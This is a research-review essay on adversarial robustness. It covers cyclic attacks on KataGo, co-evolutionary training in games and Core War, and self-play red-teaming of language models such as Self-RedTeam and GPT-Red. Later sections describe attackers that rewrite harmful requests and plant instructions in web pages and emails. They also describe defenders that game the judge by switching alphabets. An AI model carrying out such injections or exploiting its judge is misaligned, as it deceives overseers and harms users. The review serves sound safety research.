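The 26% in the table makes this attack look less compute-intensive than it was, because KataGo's original training accounts for about three quarters of the total it is compared with. The adversary used 7,337 GPU-days in all, more than the roughly 6,600 that the nine rounds added to KataGo's total.

The defence did make KataGo somewhat more robust. The team trained another adversary without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, and this adversary did well at 512 visits but won only 4% of games at 4,096. The original KataGo was not this resistant to the original adversary. But the defence also made KataGo weaker, and the final version lost 66% of its games against the version it had started from. This training method traded strength for robustness, although the rules of Go don't require such a trade-off.

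KataGo and the other Go programs known to be vulnerable used, or probably used, convolutional networks, so researchers trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. A retrained cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

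The adversary's large share of computation in the last row is misleading, because the transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days and most of the adversary's total came from the original attack on KataGo. Retraining the adversary against the transformer took about 410 GPU-days. The transformer's short training is also a reason for caution, because a larger one trained for much longer might do better.

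### Where the blind spot comes from

The rules of Go can't be responsible for the cyclic weakness, because amateurs handle these positions easily. A lack of computing power can't be responsible either, at least for the known attacks. A system that let KataGo play but handed over to an amateur whenever a ring of stones appeared would keep KataGo's strength and avoid this blunder. The cause must be in the network, its training, or both.

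Wu once suggested that convolution caused the weakness. Each convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring points, so the network might learn a local test of whether a group is safe, and such a test fails when the group is a large ring. The transformer result rules this out as the only cause, since a transformer can relate any two points on the board directly. KataGo wasn't purely local either, because Wu had added a way for single layers to combine information from the whole board.

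Architecture may still affect robustness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The researchers ran 720 games against the original adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. But they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network. Training KataGo on hand-made positions had also stopped the original adversary, but new adversaries then succeeded.

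Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. When KataGo plays a copy of itself, both sides misjudge rings in the same way, so the side that could capture a ring misses the chance and the side that built it doesn't learn that it was a mistake. Because its only opponent is equally strong and reasons identically, the program has little incentive to explore unusual positions and can settle into habits that work only against itself. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research, also mentions the strategic dynamics of Go as a possible cause.

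The experiment by Ju and colleagues suggests that the weakness can arise without self-play, although they didn't design it to test this. Both of their networks learned from a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games from the ring positions. Strong players seldom let such rings form, so human games may leave the same gap in the training data as self-play does.

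Wu's current explanation focuses more on how neural networks learn: the network learns patterns that work for ordinary groups of stones and applies them to groups that form a ring, where they give the wrong answer. A group is safe if it encloses two "eyes", empty points that the opponent can't fill. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But in a ring, two eyes that look false by this rule can keep the whole group alive.

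These patterns are useful but fragile, like the non-robust features of image classifiers, and ordinary training puts just as little pressure on the network to replace them. KataGo's website lists more than 106 million training games. If rings decided one in 100,000 of them, or about 1,000 games, a network that misjudged the winner of every one would be only 0.001 percentage points less accurate overall.

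Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because adding examples has only partly worked. Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But the outcome of a fight can depend on the size of the ring, the number of empty points around each group, the sizes of their eyes and the presence of a third or fourth group. There are far too many combinations to cover by hand, whereas people need only a few examples to understand the principle. Wu considers the underlying problem "still unsolved".

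The two explanations are compatible. Self-play determines which positions a network rarely sees, and how badly it misjudges them depends on how it generalises. Tseng and colleagues' experiments can't separate the two effects, because every program they attacked had learned mainly by self-play with a deep network. To separate them, someone would have to train a program of similar strength against more varied opponents, or with a method that seeks an equilibrium, and then attack it just as hard.

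### Attacks cost more to find than to fix

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Learning to resist a known, fixed attack therefore takes much less computation than finding it. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find new attacks with much less computation.

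The ratio is less encouraging than it sounds, because a defender has to find the attacks as well as fix them, and has to keep searching until no serious attack is left. Each fix would also have to work against more than the attack that prompted it, which rarely happened in these experiments. However, the attackers always trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. A program that kept learning during the attack would be harder to exploit.

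After these experiments, KataGo added support for transformers in a July 2026 release and began switching its self-play to them in late August. Its strongest rated network is now a transformer. The project's announcements describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient, but include no results against cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' results with a transformer give little reason to think the new architecture has removed the weakness, though their program was much weaker and was not trained on hand-made positions. Testing the new networks will require an adversary trained against them, since even the 2023 networks could beat the old adversary.

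## Does co-evolution with adaptive adversaries produce robust systems?

Training against an adversary that adapts usually makes a system more robust than training on a fixed set of attacks, but it has brought exploitability close to zero only in games small enough to compute the best response exactly. The hypothesis is that a fixed set of attacks penalises only the shortcuts those attacks exploit, while an adversary that keeps adapting will penalise every shortcut that makes the system lose, until only robust solutions remain. However, the adversary has to find a shortcut before it can penalise it.

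### Sorting networks and their parasites

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) reported the first well-known success of this idea, in a search for short sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For 16 numbers, people had reduced the shortest known list from 65 steps in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

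Hillis first tried ordinary simulated evolution. He scored 65,536 networks on random test inputs, let the better half reproduce with small changes, and repeated this for up to 5,000 generations. The best network had 65 steps. Once a fairly good design had spread, almost any small change made it worse, so progress stopped. The tests had also become too easy, because after a few generations nearly every network passed most of them.

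He then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs, and it scored a point for each input that the network sharing its grid position failed to sort. When a flawed design became common, the parasites that exposed its flaw multiplied and the design lost its advantage. The best network now had 61 steps, one more than the record.

Hillis made the search easier by building in 32 steps that most of the best known networks share. He also compared only the best network from each method, although he wrote that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster. Sorting networks, unlike solutions to most tasks, can also be checked completely. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s can sort anything, and for 16 positions there are only $2^{16}=65{,}536$ such sequences, so a computer can try them all and catch any flaw the parasites missed.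 No such check exists for a large image classifier or a language model.

### How an arms race can go nowhere

If each new player in rock-paper-scissors learns only to beat the one before, the players repeat the cycle described earlier, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Every player wins all its games against its predecessor, so the training record looks like steady progress. But each player loses every game against the move that beats its own. If a draw counts as half a win, exploitability stays at 0.5, the maximum. The fourth player, which plays rock, has also forgotten how to beat paper, which the third player could do.

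A population can lose moves altogether. If all its opponents play rock, paper takes over and scissors die out. When the opponents switch to paper, the population has to rediscover scissors from nothing.

Cartlidge's doctoral thesis on co-evolution, *Rules of Engagement* (2004), describes three further problems. The two sides can settle into a mediocre balance, or specialise so narrowly against each other that other opponents can beat them. One side can also get so far ahead that the other stops learning, which Cartlidge calls disengagement. If a defender loses all its games, a slightly better defender usually loses all of them too, so selection doesn't favour the better one and both drift at random. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training their Go adversary against weaker versions of KataGo first.

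*Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), by Cartlidge and Seth Bullock, proposes another remedy. A real parasite that kills all its hosts can't survive for long, so Cartlidge and Bullock rewarded simulated parasites for moderate success. A parasite might score best by beating, say, three quarters of the hosts it met. The hosts' results then differed, which allowed selection to favor the better ones. The method helped on sorting networks and in a simpler model.

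These failures are hard to notice because each side's score depends on the other side. An attack success rate that stays at 50% could mean that both sides are improving equally fast, or that they are cycling through the same strategies. To tell the difference, researchers have to test each side against earlier versions of its opponent and against opponents it didn't train with.

### Keeping old opponents

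The simplest fix for cycling is to train against all earlier players instead of only the latest one. In fictitious play, a version George Brown proposed in 1951, each new move is the best reply to the whole history of moves. The player's strategy is to pick at random from that history. The table compares this with replying only to the last move. When two replies are equally good, the player chooses the one it did not play last.

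| Round | Reply to the last move | Exploitability | Reply to the whole history | Exploitability of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0.50 | Rock | 0.50 |
| 2 | Paper | 0.50 | Paper | 0.25 |
| 3 | Scissors | 0.50 | Paper | 0.17 |
| 4 | Rock | 0.50 | Scissors | 0.13 |
| 5 | Paper | 0.50 | Scissors | 0.10 |
| 6 | Scissors | 0.50 | Scissors | 0.08 |
| 7 | Rock | 0.50 | Rock | 0.07 |
| 10 | Rock | 0.50 | Paper | 0.05 |

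After ten rounds, the history contains rock four times and paper and scissors three times each. The best reply to this mix is paper, which wins four games in ten, draws three and loses three. Counting a draw as half a win, paper scores 0.55 per game, which is 0.05 above an even score. The mix therefore limits how much an opponent can gain, whereas the latest move on its own still loses every game to the right reply.

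Fictitious play can be slow when there are many possible strategies. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) tested it on versions of rock-paper-scissors with different numbers of moves and measured how far the final mix of moves was from equilibrium. The distance was about 0.00002 with three moves and 4.59 with 100. If the equilibrium uses all 100 moves equally, a player who always makes the same move is at a distance of $\ln 100\approx4.61$, so fictitious play ended up almost as far away as possible. This is only a rough guide, because Shi and colleagues were promoting their own method and distance from equilibrium is not the same as exploitability.

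In the same test with 100 moves, a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO) ended at a distance of 0.012. Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced it in 2017. It keeps a growing set of strategies and repeats three steps:

1. Play all the strategies in the set against one another and record the results in a table.
2. Calculate the equilibrium of the game in which players may use only those strategies.
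3. Train the best reply to that equilibrium and add it to the set. If no reply gains anything, stop.

Suppose the set starts with only rock. The best reply is paper, so paper joins. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is to always play paper, and the best reply to that is scissors. With all three in the set, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No reply gains anything against this mix, so the method stops. Exploitability stays at 0.5 until scissors join and then drops to zero, so a run whose budget ran out one step earlier would have ended as exploitable as it began.

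The stopping rule is only as reliable as the search for a best reply. Rock-paper-scissors has only three replies to check. In Go, training finds a good reply but not necessarily the best one, so failing to find a winning reply may only mean that the search was too weak. Adversarial training of image classifiers has the same problem. Filling in the results table also takes more computation as strategies are added, since 100 strategies have 4,950 pairings.

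Other projects train a population of players without solving for an equilibrium. For AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the video game StarCraft II, DeepMind trained some players only to exploit the current best ones and others to find weaknesses in the whole population. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but that ranking doesn't measure how exploitable it was.

### Poker and Stratego

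The most convincing success is in poker. The methods used there reduce regret, which is how much more a player would have won by making the best single choice in hindsight. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, if both players' average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, a perfect opponent can gain at most $2\varepsilon$ against the average of a player's past strategies. Counterfactual regret minimisation tracks regret separately at each decision point. Its bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so a bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

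In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a version of this method on heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They calculated that the best possible counter-strategy to their program would win just under a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Someone who folds every hand loses 750 times as much. In 2011 Michael Johanson and colleagues had made the same calculation for leading competition programs, which had looked strong against one another, and found that they would lose more than a tenth of a big blind per hand.

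The 2015 program stored what to do at each decision point, treating only equivalent situations as the same, so it didn't rely on a neural network to generalise from familiar situations to strange ones, as KataGo does when it fails. This isn't possible in larger games. In no-limit poker, where players choose their bet sizes, programs of the time grouped similar situations to save space. Viliam Lisý and Bowling showed in 2017 that several leading programs lost more to a simple search for good replies than they would have by folding every hand.

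In 2022, DeepMind trained DeepNash to approach an equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and about $10^{535}$ possible states. The training penalises each player for straying from a reference strategy. This penalty makes the players' strategies converge to a fixed point instead of cycling endlessly, and that point becomes the reference for the next round. DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert players online. Its exploitability is unknown because nobody can compute the best reply to it, and the KataGo results show that a high win rate against people proves little about exploitability.

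### Evolving programs to fight over memory

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which short programs share a memory of about 8,000 cells. The programs take turns executing one instruction each and can overwrite one another. A program wins by making its rivals crash while it keeps running. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and alter such programs, and kept the versions that performed best in the game.

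The researchers first evolved programs against fixed targets. For each of 294 human-written programs, they ran 1,000 steps of evolution to produce a specialist against it. For 89.1% of the human-written programs, at least one specialist could win. But individual specialists were fragile, and the average one beat or tied with only 27.9% of the programs because it had learned to exploit one particular opponent.

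The team then ran an arms race from each of 96 human-written programs. They evolved a champion to beat the original program, then another to beat both, and so on, with each new champion evolved against all the earlier ones at once. They measured a champion's generality by counting how many of 317 human-written programs it beat or tied with. Average generality rose over the rounds. It also rose when they evolved programs against only the latest champion, but keeping up to ten past champions cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. One champion beat 80% of the human-written programs.

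Within each round, the search also grouped programs by how much memory they used and how many processes they started. It kept the best program in each group so that one early success couldn't displace all the others. When the team removed this safeguard, the search produced weaker programs, especially in later rounds.

Champions from separate runs came to behave more alike, although their code remained just as varied. This suggests that Core War, unlike rock-paper-scissors, rewards a general-purpose way of fighting. This convergence is weak and appears only in averages over many runs. It also slows down, and on the logarithmic curve that the team fitted, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. If generality follows a similar curve, each further gain of a given size requires multiplying the number of rounds. Part of the slowdown comes from the method, since a new champion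 makes up a tenth of the opposition after ten rounds but only a hundredth after a hundred.

These results measure how well the champions handle unfamiliar opponents, not how exploitable they are, because none of the 317 human-written programs had adapted to the champions. A stricter test would run 1,000 steps of evolution against one finished champion. That approach worked well against human-written programs, so it would probably beat many of the champions too.

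### A language model that attacks itself

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) applied the idea to harmful requests. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make it harder to judge correctly, and the defender answers it. Each can reason privately before acting. A second model, the judge, then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

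The defender scores for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and avoiding harmful answers, and the attacker gets the opposite score. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker also gets a reward for keeping each request's original intent, so that it can't turn every request into a harmful one.

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about an idealised version of the game. The attacker $\pi_A$ chooses a prompt $y_A$, the defender $\pi_D$ gives an answer $y_D$, and the judge awards a score $r$:

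$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big].$$

An unsafe answer scores $-1$, a refusal scores 0, and other safe answers score between 0 and 1. According to the theorem, the defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe answer to every possible prompt.

To prove this, suppose that one prompt still gets an unsafe answer at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by switching strategies. An attacker could bring the average score down to $-1$ by sending only that prompt, so the score must already be that low. But the defender could then gain by refusing everything, which never scores below 0. This contradicts the equilibrium assumption, so no such prompt exists.

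In the theorem, "safe" means safe according to the judge, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The proof also treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model answers some prompt unsafely 10% of the time and gives a safe answer worth 0.5 the rest of the time. Its average score on that prompt is 0.35, so an attacker may have no reason to use it, and the proof doesn't rule out this case.

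The real game also penalises a defender for refusing harmless requests, unlike the ideal one. Liu and colleagues treat this as a restriction on which defenders are allowed, and argue that the theorem still holds. But the proof depends on a defender that refuses everything, which the restriction excludes. The proof would instead need a permitted defender that is safe on every prompt. One may exist in principle, but whether a given network can become one is the question at issue.

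The experiments are more informative. The table shows attack success rates on four standard sets of harmful prompts for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. For both trained versions, training also included ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general abilities.

| Test set | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
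| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |

Self-play did better on three of the four and about equally well on the other. Both versions still answered at least 96% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Self-play also kept the attacker's tactics more varied. When the defender was frozen, 86.3% of the attacker's prompts used the same tactic, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

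Liu and colleagues also tried three automated attack methods from other teams, which search for weaknesses in the specific model being attacked. On the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play cut the success rate of one method from 21.8% to 10.8% and of another from 17.0% to 10.5%. The success rate of the third, which works over several messages, fell from 76% to 66%. Across three sizes of Qwen model, the third method's success rate after self-play was between 62% and 80%. These defenders are far from the equilibrium in the theorem.

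### What other teams found

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results for Self-RedTeam in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reprints them. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Paulus and colleagues found a larger improvement on WildJailbreak than Liu and colleagues had, with the attack success rate falling from 85.9% to 41.1%. But on DAN it fell only from 39.3% to 36.6%, whereas Liu and colleagues reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. The gains on HarmBench and WildGuardTest were about two percentage points each.

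The trained model also became more cautious in these measurements. The share of requests it answered in one harmless set fell from 95.6% to 82.8%, while Liu and colleagues had found a slight rise on the same set. Paulus and colleagues were comparing Self-RedTeam with their own method and may have tested an earlier version of Self-RedTeam, since their paper came out months before the final version. Their method trains separate attacker and defender models, and cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 8.5%. This suggests that how the two sides learn matters as much as whether both adapt.

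All of these are fixed test sets. No one seems to have trained a new attacker against a finished Self-RedTeam model. KataGo failed that kind of test in Tseng and colleagues' experiment, even after nine rounds of attack and defence.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, trained attackers and defenders in alternation and ran into two of the old problems. When both sides started untrained, the defender got ahead too easily, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. Giving the attacker a head start produced safer defenders on average, though results varied a lot between runs. The attackers also settled on a narrow set of approaches, which may be why the defenders remained weak on DAN, whose attacks have a different style. Two published techniques for keeping a model's word choices varied did not solve this, since an attacker can vary its wording without changing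 its strategy.

A small follow-up study from November 2026, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), confirmed the narrowing. Tava measured how much an attacker's prompts for the same request differed from one another. This variety rose at first in two of the three runs, but after 12 rounds, each with two updates to the attacker, it had fallen to between 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's level in all three. Over the same rounds, the attackers' success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. An attacker's success rate can therefore rise while its prompts become less varied. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used only 26 requests and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results.

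In the largest experiment of this kind, OpenAI trained an attacker and defenders at the same time (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., *GPT-Red*, 2026). The attacker learned to plant instructions in web pages, emails and files that another model reads while it works. In a smaller controlled comparison, defenders that faced a learning attacker became more robust, and improved faster, than defenders that faced a fixed one. With few exceptions, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the two sides weren't just cycling through the same strategies.

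Wallace and colleagues also found that facing many defenders with different strengths may keep attackers from narrowing. Attackers that faced a single defender often settled on one type of attack. Those that faced many learned to probe each defender for its weaknesses, and many of their attacks failed against the other defenders.

The company used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios left out of training, GPT-Red then succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against the new model. GPT-5.6 also withstood all the attacks that people had written for a 2025 competition. These results are impressive, but GPT-Red had helped to train the model, and the competitors had targeted older models and had no chance to adapt to this one. On other sets of strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks, GPT-5.6's resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%, though some of the failures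 reflect ambiguous cases or grading errors.

### What would make the adversary good enough?

A useful adversary has to be strong, which makes it expensive. In experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues, a defender trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker still failed on 31.7% of WildJailbreak prompts, while one trained against an attacker twice that size failed on 21.2%. Self-RedTeam needs little computing compared with most training. It takes less than 50% longer than training on fixed attacks, and a run lasts a few hours on four chips. GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's production models. A large company can afford that, but few outsiders could pay as much to check the result.

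Making an attacker stronger doesn't by itself make its attacks more varied, because rewarding success encourages it to repeat whatever works. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest also rewarding it for strategies it hasn't used recently. So far, there is better evidence for training the attacker against many defenders. Continuing to train the defender against old attackers should also help, as it did in Core War, by keeping the defender from forgetting how to handle them.

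Even a varied adversary can only use the kinds of attack its designers allow. Self-RedTeam's attacker sends a single message, which may be why the multi-message attack remained so successful. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red was trained less on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content. An outside attacker would not have these limits, yet most projects test their defenders mainly with their own attackers and standard test sets. *ACEA* (2026) proposes a common arena in which any attacker can face any defender, and argues that earlier work offered none.

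The judge may be the hardest part to get right. If it labels a harmful answer safe, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it, so neither has an incentive to correct the mistake, however long they train. KataGo had a similar problem in self-play, where both players misjudged the same positions. Players can also learn to exploit a judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave defenders no reward for answers that switched to another alphabet, because this was an easy way to evade the scoring.

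Liu and colleagues checked for this by training with one judge and testing with another. Most of the safety gains remained, so the model probably had not just learned the first judge's quirks, although two judges can make the same mistakes. Where possible, Wallace and colleagues used tasks that a simple program can score, such as keeping a number secret. Even then, attackers found ambiguous cases in which the program counted a reasonable answer as a failure. Hillis did not have this problem because a program can check with certainty whether sixteen numbers are in order.
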